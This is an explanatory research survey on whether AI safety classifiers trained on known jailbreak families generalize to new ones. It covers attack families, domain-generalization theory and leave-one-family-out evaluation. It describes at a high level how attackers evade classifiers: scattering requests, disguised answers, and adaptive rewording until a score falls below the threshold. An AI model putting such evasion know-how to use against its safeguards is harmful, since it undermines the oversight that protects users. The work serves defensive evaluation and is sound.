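# Can Safety Classifiers Trained on Known Attack Families Generalize to New Ones?

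## What is a safety classifier, and when is an attack new to it?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, or the answer to a prompt, as harmful or acceptable. It runs as a separate system alongside a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers also train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, but that training has gaps. People exploit them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A classifier may catch a harmful request that the language model fails to refuse. Developers can also retrain the classifier much more often than the language model (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*).

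Safety classifiers learn from examples of known jailbreaks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem domain generalization, which means learning from several sources of data to predict well on a source absent from training. Applying their work to jailbreaks takes some care, mostly because an attack can be "new" in several ways.

### Kinds of classifier

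A fine-tuned text model is a language model that a developer has trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, so that it does little except tell the two apart. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists several in current use, including Meta's Llama Guard series, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and WildGuard from the research institute Ai2.

A general-purpose language model can be prompted to act as a classifier without extra training. It receives written instructions along with the text to judge, and a program parses its reply. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use Google's Gemini 2.5 models this way, and note that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tried prompting for Anthropic's filters,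 but chose fine-tuning because fine-tuned classifiers were cheaper to run and let them fix weaknesses systematically.

The line between fine-tuned and prompted classifiers is blurry. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a fine-tuned model that reads its policy as text when it is used, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports scores on a test with policies supplied at run time: 88.2 for a small fine-tuned model and 88.8 for a far larger general-purpose model that had not been fine-tuned as a safety classifier. A prompted model has no dedicated training set of jailbreaks against which an attack could count as new, though its general training may well have included some jailbreaks.

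An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the answering model instead of the text. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe averages these over the prompt to get a vector h(x) and computes a weighted sum:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

Training finds the weights w and the constant b. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) fits such a probe on only 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, after rescaling the activations. Probes add almost no computation, since the answering model has already computed the activations. However, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes, a probe works only with the model it was fitted to and cannot screen a prompt before that model starts processing it.

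Classifiers also differ in which text they check. An input classifier screens the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer; the one Sharma and colleagues built scores it after every token, so the system can stop a reply midway. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found that attackers could evade this pair by scattering a request through innocent-looking text or by having the model answer in disguised terms. The paper replaces them with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

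Whether a classifier reads the prompt or the answer matters for unfamiliar attacks, because a prompt may look like nothing in the training data and still produce an answer that looks like many other harmful answers. But Kramár and colleagues study only prompts, and most tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks also cover only prompts.

### Wrappers, payloads and attack families

Many jailbreaks combine a wrapper, which is reusable text that gets around the model's training, with a payload, which is the harmful request placed inside it. Piet and colleagues call these the "exploit" and the "payload". Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak strategy universal if it works for the vast majority of requests in some subject area. Such a strategy is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

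A test can change either the payload, which is the harmful request, or the wrapper around it, and the two changes are not equally hard for a detector. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tests new payloads by checking detection on harmful goals absent from the detector's calibration data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of payload and wrapper. It puts 850 different harmful requests into one known wrapper, which ends in a machine-optimized string of characters, and runs MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal states with those of stored harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK caught 0.7% of the attacks with the optimized string and 96.9% without it, so the string was hiding requests that MTK could otherwise recognise. Llama-2 showed much the same pattern. But with or without the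 string, MTK caught nearly everything on Mistral and very little on Vicuna, so the hiding depends on the model as well as the wrapper.

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same strategy. The families below recur in the literature, including in the test suite of *TERM* (2026) and the survey in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026).

- Role-play: the prompt casts the model as a character, or sets a fictional scene, to which the usual rules supposedly do not apply.
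- Claimed authority: the user pretends to hold special privileges, such as an administrator's.
- Encoding: the attacker disguises the request with a cipher, odd spelling or a little-used language.
- Optimized suffixes: a search program finds a string of characters that, added to a request, makes compliance likelier.
- Many examples: a long prompt displays exchange after exchange in which an assistant complied.
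- Multi-turn: the attacker begins innocently and escalates over several messages.
- Automated rewriting: a second language model rewords the request repeatedly and keeps whatever gets further.

The borders between attack families are loose, and researchers draw them differently. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack a chatbot, then labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations by strategy. Most conversations needed more than one label. Their scheme puts many-example attacks and gradual escalation in the same family. It treats automation as a separate dimension, because automation describes how the attacker made the prompt rather than how the prompt works. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, instead divide attacks into four broad types and fifteen narrower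 patterns. Whether a many-example attack belongs to a new family for a classifier trained on gradual escalation therefore depends on which scheme one uses.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers output a score, and the system flags any prompt that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

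Take ten harmless prompts and five attacks from each of two invented families:

| Prompts | Scores | Flagged above 0.70 | Flagged above 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Family A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.18 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Family B | 0.65, 0.62, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the FPR is 0%, and the TPR is 80% for family A and 0% for family B. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises the TPR for family B to 100% but also raises the FPR to 10%.

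AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Each family here has five attacks to compare with ten harmless prompts, which gives 50 pairs. In family A, four attacks score higher than all ten harmless prompts and the fifth scores higher than five, so the attack scores higher in 45 pairs. In family B, every attack scores higher than nine harmless prompts, which also gives 45 pairs. Both families therefore have an AUROC of 0.90, although the stricter threshold catches most of the attacks in family A and none in family B.

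Real detectors behave like this too. Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 for the detector MTK on the optimized-suffix family on Llama-2. It detected 11.4% of these attacks when 5.4% of harmless prompts triggered it, and 100% when 7.6% did.

Operators usually set the threshold by scoring a sample of harmless prompts. For an FPR of 5%, they pick the score that only the top 5% of the sample exceed. The acceptable FPR depends on the volume of prompts. Out of a million harmless prompts, an FPR of 1% blocks 10,000, and an FPR of 0.05% blocks 500. Developers sometimes accept more false alarms when the stakes are high. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around dangerous cybersecurity topics, in which the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model block requests that are probably benign.

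### A family as a domain

In domain generalization, a domain is a source of data with its own probability distribution P(x, y). Here x is a prompt and y its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. Ordinary training pools the examples from all the training domains and looks for the classifier f that makes the average error smallest:

minimize (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over all n examples, and the loss is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Training a classifier to minimize the average loss is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and Kramár and colleagues train their probes in essentially this way. The formula ignores which domain each example came from, so using a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data lowers the average loss, even if that feature predicts nothing elsewhere.

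A natural approach is to treat each attack family as a domain. Piet and colleagues set up the problem similarly, with time in place of family. They assume that the mix of prompts may change while the correct label for any given prompt stays fixed. That seems reasonable for jailbreaks but is not guaranteed, because labels depend on a policy that can change. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. For many of those prompts, only the company's list of what to block had changed.

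There is a worse misfit. In a textbook case of domain generalization, one domain might be photographs and another sketches, with cats and dogs in both. An attack family contains only attacks. Within it y is always 1, so there is no FPR or AUROC to compute, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score. The harmless prompts have to come from somewhere else, and the researcher decides where. A test domain is really a mixture,

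P = π · (attacks from the family) + (1 − π) · (harmless prompts from another source)

where π is the share of attacks. The family fixes only the attacks. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, sample harmless prompts so as to keep the ratio found in their full dataset.

The choice affects training as well as testing. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) includes six datasets that are entirely malicious and five that are entirely harmless. Any feature that reveals which of these datasets a prompt came from, such as the layout of an email, therefore also reveals its label. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but not in a new domain.

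Tehabsim and colleagues show how much the choice of harmless prompts can affect a detector's measured performance, even when the attacks stay the same. They set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR using Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The actual FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought the FPR back near its target but reduced detection. A linear probe on Llama-2 went from catching 95.4% of attacks, averaged over twelve families, to catching 70.5%. Part of the reason is that Dolly prompts had also served as harmless examples in building both detectors, so they scored unusually low. But the probe and the attacks were the same for both figures, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold.

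### What counts as new

The mildest kind of novelty is a new variant of a known family, such as another role-play scenario with different names and wording. A test that randomly splits all its jailbreaks into training and test sets mostly measures how well a classifier handles such variants, since nearly every test prompt has close relatives in the training data.

A new family is a strategy with no examples in training. To simulate one, Hawkins and colleagues removed all prompts of one pattern, trained on the rest, and tested on the removed prompts. They did this for each of five patterns, which is a form of leave-one-domain-out testing. However, three of the five belong to one broad type, in which the prompt claims special status for the model, so when one of these was removed, the other two were still in training. Detecting the removed pattern is then harder than detecting a new variant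 of a known one, but probably easier than detecting a strategy nobody has thought of yet.

Fomin holds out whole datasets instead. A new dataset can contain familiar attack strategies, but collected by different people, in a different format and with different payloads. It can also mix several families. A classifier may therefore do badly on a new dataset for reasons other than an unfamiliar attack strategy.

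One can also split the data by date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month record from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This kind of split comes closest to what an operator would experience, but it mixes new variants, new families and changes in what ordinary users ask. The record also covers only human-written, single-message, universal jailbreaks, and part of it is simulated from the votes that jailbreaks received on a public website. Machine-made attacks may change faster than the ones in this record.

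An attack stops being new soon after someone reports it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Within weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms during routine coding. That figure measures how well the classifier blocks a known technique, and is little evidence of how it would handle the next one.

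An adaptive attacker changes an attack in response to the classifier. A variant, family, dataset or later month is a distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier, so the share of it that the classifier catches is a meaningful measure. An adaptive attacker's prompts do depend on the classifier, and the attacker needs only one that works. Piet and colleagues and Tehabsim and colleagues both assume there is no adaptive attacker. Kramár and colleagues consider adaptive attacks and report that their methods, which help with several fixed shifts, do little to reduce the success of these attacks. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack their final system, and the attackers found one serious weakness in roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. An adaptive attacker doesn't have to invent a new family and can instead reword a familiar jailbreak until its score falls below the threshold.

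## What can theory promise about an attack family never seen in training?

Any guarantee about an unseen attack family requires an assumption about how that family relates to the ones in the training data. Without one, the new family could consist of exactly the attacks that the classifier gets wrong, no matter how much data it was trained on. The theorems below differ mainly in what they assume. Most of them do not model an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

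### Families as random draws

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) first formalized domain generalization. In its main example, a machine measures thousands of cells in a patient's blood sample, and an expert marks which ones are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The distribution of cells differs somewhat from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. The aim is to mark the next patient's cells automatically.

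The key assumption is that all patients, past and future, are independent draws from one population. In symbols, there is a distribution μ over domains. Sampling happens in two stages: first K domains from μ, then m labelled examples from each. A good classifier f is one with a low expected error on a fresh domain:

R(f) = average over domains P from μ of [ average over (x, y) from P of loss(f(x), y) ]

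For jailbreaks, μ stands for whatever process produces attack families, each mixed with harmless prompts from some other source.

The two stages explain why the number of families matters so much. Suppose a classifier's error rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.3. A test on K families with m prompts each then estimates the average error with a standard error of at most about

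√(0.3²/K + 0.25/(Km))

With 12 families of 1,000 prompts each, that is 8.7 percentage points, and it falls to 2.8 if the same 12,000 prompts are spread over 120 families. Collecting a million prompts for each of the 12 families would still leave it at 8.7, because the first term under the root does not depend on m, the number of prompts per family.

Training has the same limit, since a classifier can overfit to the families it has seen as well as to individual prompts. Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove a bound on the gap between training error and error on new domains, and it contains a term proportional to 1/√K that does not shrink as m grows. A longer follow-up, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), shows that its method approaches the best achievable error as the number of domains grows, even if the number of examples per domain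 stays bounded. It also suggests that when examples far outnumber domains, cutting each domain down to roughly K examples loses little accuracy. That claim is about convergence rates, so it may not hold for a large classifier trained on a dozen families.

In both papers, the classifier also has access to the new patient's whole unlabelled sample before it labels any cell, and can adjust to it. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this between domain generalization proper, which allows no access to the test domain, and domain adaptation, which does. A safety classifier rarely has such a sample, because live traffic mixes prompts together without marking which ones belong to the same new family. How much this matters depends on the problem. On blood samples from 25 test patients, the adjusting classifier of 2011 had an error rate of 2.29%, compared with 2.32% for one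 trained on pooled data. In a synthetic test from 2021, where the correct boundary rotated from domain to domain, the pooled classifier did no better than guessing even with 256 domains, while the adjusting one kept improving.

### What a perfect record on K families proves

If families really are random draws, one can work out how much a successful test shows. Say that a classifier catches a family if it flags at least 90% of the attacks in it (any fixed standard will do). Let q be the share of families that it would miss, weighted by how likely each is to arise. The chance of catching K independently drawn families in a row is (1 − q)^K. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on q after a perfect record:

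q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Held-out families, all caught | Share of families the classifier may still miss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Hawkins and colleagues held out five patterns, so even a perfect result in their test would have been compatible with missing nearly half of all families. The tests by Tehabsim and colleagues included twelve attack families. With twelve families held out, the upper bound on the share missed is 22% if all twelve are caught and 34% if one gets through. Testing more prompts per family affects these figures only by settling whether a given family counts as caught.

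The real bound is usually somewhat worse than the one in the table, because families are often related, as three of Hawkins and colleagues' five patterns are. If twelve families are effectively only four, the bound is 53%. In leave-one-domain-out testing, the K results also come from different classifiers with overlapping training data, so they are not independent and the calculation is only approximate.

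A low average error can also hide a few terrible families. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, where DG is short for domain generalization, use a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality to pass from the average family to most families. With probability at least 1 − κ, the error on a random new family is no more than

mean error + √((1 − κ)/κ) × standard deviation across families

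If the mean error is 5% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the error is at most 35% for 90% of families (κ = 0.1). For 99% of families, the formula gives a bound above 100%, which is uninformative.

### A bound for one particular family

An operator worried about one specific new family needs a measure of how far it lies from the known ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, supply a measure and a bound that uses it. Let the source S be the known families with their harmless prompts, and the target T the new family with its own. Let H be a class of classifiers, such as all linear probes on one layer of a language model. Then every h in H satisfies

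error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error is the classifier's error on fresh prompts from the known families, which is what a test with a random split measures.

The divergence d(S, T), which ranges from 0 to 2, is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source prompts and how often it disagrees on target prompts. Differences between S and T that can't change the output of any classifier in H therefore don't count. In practice, one estimates the divergence by training another classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts, which requires no harmful-or-harmless labels. Half the divergence is roughly 1 minus the sum of this classifier's error rates on source and target prompts. (Strictly, this classifier has to come from a richer class than H, built from the disagreements between pairs.) The divergence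 is large for an unfamiliar encoding, which is easy to tell from ordinary jailbreaks, and small for a reworded role-play, where the classifier can do little better than guess.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H could reach. If it is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, so one that fits the source will do badly on the target. With jailbreaks, λ can be large because the class is too weak. For example, a small text model that can't decode a cipher can't tell harmful enciphered requests from harmless ones. λ can also be large because the labelling rule changes, as it did when Anthropic rewrote its biology policy. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) distinguish shifts in the inputs from shifts in how inputs relate to labels in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*. They prove that under the second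 kind of shift, any model that fits its training domains well must make some error on new domains.

In an invented example, the source and target are each half attacks and half harmless prompts, and the harmless prompts come from one shared pool. Because of this shared half, ½ d cannot exceed 0.5.

| New family | Source error | ½ d | λ | Bound on total error | Attacks missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
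| Reworded role-play | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar encoding | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 100% |

The last column is twice the bound because attacks are half of the prompts and every error might be a missed attack. If attacks were only a tenth of the prompts, a total error of 8% could mean that the classifier misses 80% of the attacks.

The bound is an upper limit on error, so a classifier may do far better. For example, if every prompt in a new family opened with the same odd greeting, the family would be easy to recognise and the divergence would be large, but a classifier that ignored the greeting might still catch every prompt. The bound also cannot serve as a certificate, because estimating the divergence from finite samples adds another term. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, with 10,000 unlabelled prompts each from the known families and the new one, that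 term is about 11, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The estimate also requires a sample of the new family, which an operator could instead label and use to test the classifier directly. The bound is useful for separating the possible reasons for a failure: weak performance on known families, distance between the known and new families, or the lack of any classifier in the class that fits both.

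### Mixtures of known families, and beyond

People often say that classifiers interpolate well but extrapolate badly. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) define both terms precisely in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. An interpolation is a mixture of the known domains with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In an extrapolation, the weights still sum to 1, but each can be as low as −α, which exaggerates the differences between domains.

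Interpolation is the easy case, because a classifier's error rate on a mixture of known families is the average of its error rates on those families, weighted by their shares of the mixture. If the error rates on three known families are 2%, 6% and 10%, the error rate on any mixture of them is at most 10%. With α = 0.5, the worst extrapolation gives the third family a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of −0.5, so the error rate is 2 × 10% − 0.5 × 2% − 0.5 × 6% = 16%.

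New jailbreaks can differ from the training data more than even this notion of extrapolation allows. Reweighting known families cannot produce a kind of prompt that none of them contains, so neither definition covers a new cipher.

To compare training methods, Rosenfeld and colleagues set up a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks a classifier, an opponent picks a combination of the known domains, and the learner incurs the resulting loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single classifier in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

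For interpolation, the best possible regret grows like log T, and ordinary training on everything seen so far achieves that rate. Extrapolation is harder. Against an opponent who must fix the whole sequence in advance, regret grows at least like √T. A noisy version of ordinary training matches this rate, but only if it can use a subroutine that solves a hard optimization problem. The paper proves that achieving regret that grows slower than T is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Against an opponent who sees each classifier before choosing, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks. The proof uses two simple loss functions, and the opponent switches between them depending on the learner's last move.

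The results assume strongly convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This assumption holds for a linear probe with a standard penalty on large weights, but not for a fine-tuned language model. The negative results are unlikely to depend on the assumption, though, because it makes the learner's task easier.

### Can a cleverer method beat ordinary training?

Ordinary training does not use family labels, which seems wasteful. The best-known theoretical answer comes from a paper whose title and main claim changed between versions.

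The first version, by Li and colleagues, proves upper bounds only. With K domains of m examples each, the excess error of ordinary training (its expected error on new domains minus that of the best classifier in the class) shrinks at a rate of

1/√(Km) + 1/√K

times a factor for how complex the class is. An upper bound for one method says nothing about what other methods can achieve, and the paper accordingly stops at a challenge: anyone who claims to beat ordinary training should prove a faster rate, or prove that their class of classifiers extrapolates. It also conjectures that specialised methods differ mostly in how strongly they restrain the classifier's complexity, and recommends choosing that strength by testing on whole held-out domains.

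In May 2024 Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues revised the paper, retitled it *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, and added lower bounds on the minimax excess error, the excess error of the best possible algorithm on the hardest problem of a given kind. These bounds shrink at the same rate as the upper bound for ordinary training, with fairly close constants. So no general-purpose method can do substantially better than ordinary training across all such problems.

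Gouk and colleagues prove this for three kinds of problem, all of which assume that a prompt's correct label is the same in every domain. In the first and broadest kind, the domains can differ in any other way. In the second, any two domains are within a distance σ of each other, and ordinary training then loses at most σ on top of the usual overfitting, even with few domains. In the third, any example that can occur in one domain can occur in all of them, and its frequency differs between domains by no more than a fixed factor. The 1/√K term then disappears, and plenty of data from a single domain is enough if the class contains the correct labelling rule. Attack families hardly fit this third kind, since role-play jailbreaks practically never contain optimized suffixes.

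The result rules out gaining an advantage from the family labels alone. It concerns the hardest problem in each set, so a method built on a true assumption about jailbreaks could still have an advantage on jailbreaks. Such a method may still need many training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that one popular invariance method needs more training domains than there are shifting features, even in the linear case.

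### Do jailbreaks fit the assumptions?

The assumption that new families are random draws is the least realistic. Even an attacker who did draw families at random could keep drawing until one worked. Against a classifier that misses 5% of families, 20 draws give a 64% chance of success. Attackers also abandon families that fail and share those that succeed, so the missed 5% can come to make up most of the attacks that matter. The distribution μ then depends on the classifier, and an average over the old μ no longer describes the threat. Dong and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the test domains are independent of the training domains. An attacker who tests prompts on the deployed classifier violates this assumption too, because the classifier depends on its training families.

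However, many new jailbreaks seem to recombine old techniques, which ought to keep them close to the training data. Gouk and colleagues analyze the case where every domain mixes the same components in different proportions. The distance between two domains is then at most half the sum of the absolute differences in their component shares. A family that is 70% role-play prompts and 30% claimed-authority prompts lies within 0.3 of one that is 40% role-play and 60% claimed-authority, so σ is well below its maximum of 1.

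A mixture of this kind contains some prompts of one sort and some of the other, but attackers often combine strategies within a single attack, as in most of the student conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues labelled. A mixture of plain role-plays and plain encoded requests doesn't include a role-play that carries an encoded request, so neither the distance formula nor the interpolation result covers that attack. A classifier might still catch it by recognising the role-play, or the encoding might hide the words that the classifier relied on. None of these theorems shows which will happen, and it probably varies from one combination to the next.

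### Five predictions

The theory gives no usable error rate for a real classifier, but it suggests what experiments should find. The last of these predictions rests on an impossibility proof. The others are tendencies, and a particular classifier could be an exception.

1. Random splits overstate performance on new families. When the test prompts come from the training families, the test never samples the variation between families, which is where the 1/√K term comes from.

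2. The loss grows with distance from the nearest known family. This follows from the Ben-David bound with that nearest family as the source. Since the bound is an upper limit, some distant families should turn out to be easy, while bad surprises close to a well-learned family should be rare.

3. More families help more than more prompts per family. Going from 12 families to 48 halves the 1/√K term, and no number of extra prompts from the original 12 does that. The advantage should shrink if the added families are near-copies of old ones.

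4. Family labels help only under strong conditions. A training method that uses them should beat well-tuned ordinary training only where it builds in something true about how jailbreaks vary, and gains on one set of families should often vanish on another.

5. No guarantee covers a family that an opponent chooses after seeing the classifier. A detection rate on held-out families, however high, describes families that somebody picked without regard to that classifier.

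## How should detection of an unseen family be measured?

Researchers cannot collect attacks that do not exist yet, so leave-one-domain-out testing leaves each known family out of training in turn and tests the classifier on it. Information about that family can still leak in if its payloads or near-copies of its prompts remain in the training data, or if the researcher uses the family to pick the threshold. This makes the test easier than detecting a family that is actually new.

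### Leaving one family out

With K families, the procedure is as follows.

1. List the families and fix a rule for assigning prompts to them before training anything. If a prompt combines two strategies, exclude it from training whenever either one is the held-out family.
2. Group near-duplicates across the whole collection, and never split a group between training and test.
3. Split the payloads into one pool for training and another for testing.
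4. Split the harmless prompts three ways: for training, for setting the threshold and for testing. Reserve at least one whole source for testing.
5. Pick a family and remove it from everything that shapes the classifier, including stored reference prompts and any examples in a prompted classifier's instructions.
6. Train on the remaining K − 1 families, choose the settings using those families alone, set the threshold for the intended FPR, and then change nothing.
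7. Score the held-out family and the harmless test prompts. Record the TPR and the FPR that actually results.
8. Train a second classifier with part of the family included, and score both classifiers on the rest of it. The difference in TPR is the generalization gap for that family.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 for every family, each time with several random seeds.

Step 8 separates families that are hard because they are unfamiliar from families that are hard in any case. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) makes this comparison for attacks on websites, a neighbouring field with the same problem. In one family, path traversal, the attacker tries to reach files that a website is not meant to expose. Each model was allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless requests. ModernBERT, a small text model, flagged between 50% and 81% of path-traversal attacks when it had not trained on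 the family, and nearly all of the same requests when it had. The range comes from ten training runs on the same data, so a single run could have given a misleading figure.

Near-duplicates can make a random split almost useless for measuring detection of unseen attacks. In the network-traffic data of *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), records from one attack session are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Under that split, two standard methods, a random forest and XGBoost, both detected 100% of known attacks. On attack types absent from training, the random forest detected 76% and XGBoost detected 40%. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless, so removing one harmless dataset from training still left copies of some of its prompts in other datasets.

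If the same harmful requests, or payloads, recur under several wrappers, a classifier may recognize an old request inside a new wrapper and appear to generalize. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats the equivalent problem in images as a leak. A standard dataset of rotated handwritten digits reuses the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each angle its own digits. Piet and colleagues similarly assigned a unique payload to each jailbreak that lacked one.

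The opposite error is to put only harmful requests inside wrappers, which lets a classifier identify them by the wrapper alone. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) avoids this by writing a harmless twin for each harmful request, sharing as many words as possible, and placing both in the same wrapper. It uses 261 wrappers. The design assumes that a jailbreak around a harmless question is acceptable. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, regardless of its content, would need different labels.

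The harmless test prompts should also come from sources the detector was not trained on. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, test detectors on recorded sessions of AI agents, some of them compromised. When they hold out an attack family, they also hold out harmless sessions from the same hosts. For a prompt collection whose attacks came from one forum, the equivalent would be to hold out that forum's ordinary posts as well. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) instead splits one harmless collection 70/20/10 between training, validation and test. Its detector, built to catch attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, raised no false alarms. But the harmless test prompts were of a kind it had trained on, so this result is weak evidence of its false positive rate on unfamiliar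 traffic.

### Family, category, dataset or time period

A researcher can hold out other units than a family, and each choice leaves something different familiar.

| Held out | What is new to the classifier | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| One family | The attack strategy | Related strategies, payloads, format |
| A category of related families | The strategy and its close relatives | Payloads, format |
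| One dataset | The source, its format and its payloads | Strategies that other datasets also contain |
| A later time period | Whatever has changed, including what ordinary users ask | Most attacks, since old ones stay in use |

Holding out an entire category avoids the overlap between related patterns found in the test by Hawkins and colleagues. How much this changes the measured accuracy depends on the related datasets. In Fomin's data, accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71% with one dataset of these requests held out and 45% with both held out, while accuracy on jailbreaks hardly changed.

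A time split tests a detector only on the changes that occurred in that period, even though it looks like the most realistic test. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own labels, and over their ten-month record it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1%. On two automated families that were not in the record, it caught only 9% and 12% of prompts. Someone who saw only the time-split result would have concluded that the detector copes with new attacks.

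The threshold also has to be set using data from before the test period. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this, and chooses among saved versions of the model in the same way. The FPR may then miss its target in the test, as it could for an operator. In the network-traffic study, thresholds meant to give an FPR of 1% gave between 1.4% and 1.6% on later traffic.

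Holding out an attack family or category is the most direct test of whether a classifier generalizes to new families. Holding out a dataset is a useful second test because it shows how much performance depends on format and collection method.

### Choosing settings without looking at the answer

Training a classifier involves many choices besides the data, such as how strongly to penalise large weights, when to stop training and which layer a probe should read. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call making these choices model selection, and argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for it. Their testbed, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets and implements three such rules.

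Training-domain validation holds out 20% of each training domain, pools the held-out data and selects the settings with the highest accuracy on that pool. This makes sense if the new domain resembles the training domains.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation repeats the holdout inside the training data. For each candidate setting, the researcher trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it. The researcher then retrains on all the training domains using the setting with the best average score. The method assumes that domains are random draws from one population, as in the theory of Blanchard and colleagues. With 12 families and 20 candidate settings, holding out each family in turn takes 12 × 20 × 11 = 2,640 training runs before the final retraining, compared with 240 for training-domain validation. This is manageable for linear probes but may require too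 much computation for fine-tuned language models.

Test-domain validation picks the settings that do best on examples from the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

For ordinary training, average accuracy was 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with cross-validation and 68.9% with the oracle. Most of the gap between the two legitimate rules comes from one synthetic dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the domain affects how images relate to labels. Without it, the three averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. Cross-validation may also suffer because several datasets have only four domains, leaving two for training after one is held out for testing and another for validation. This handicap would be smaller with a dozen attack families, so it is unclear which of the two rules is better for jailbreaks.

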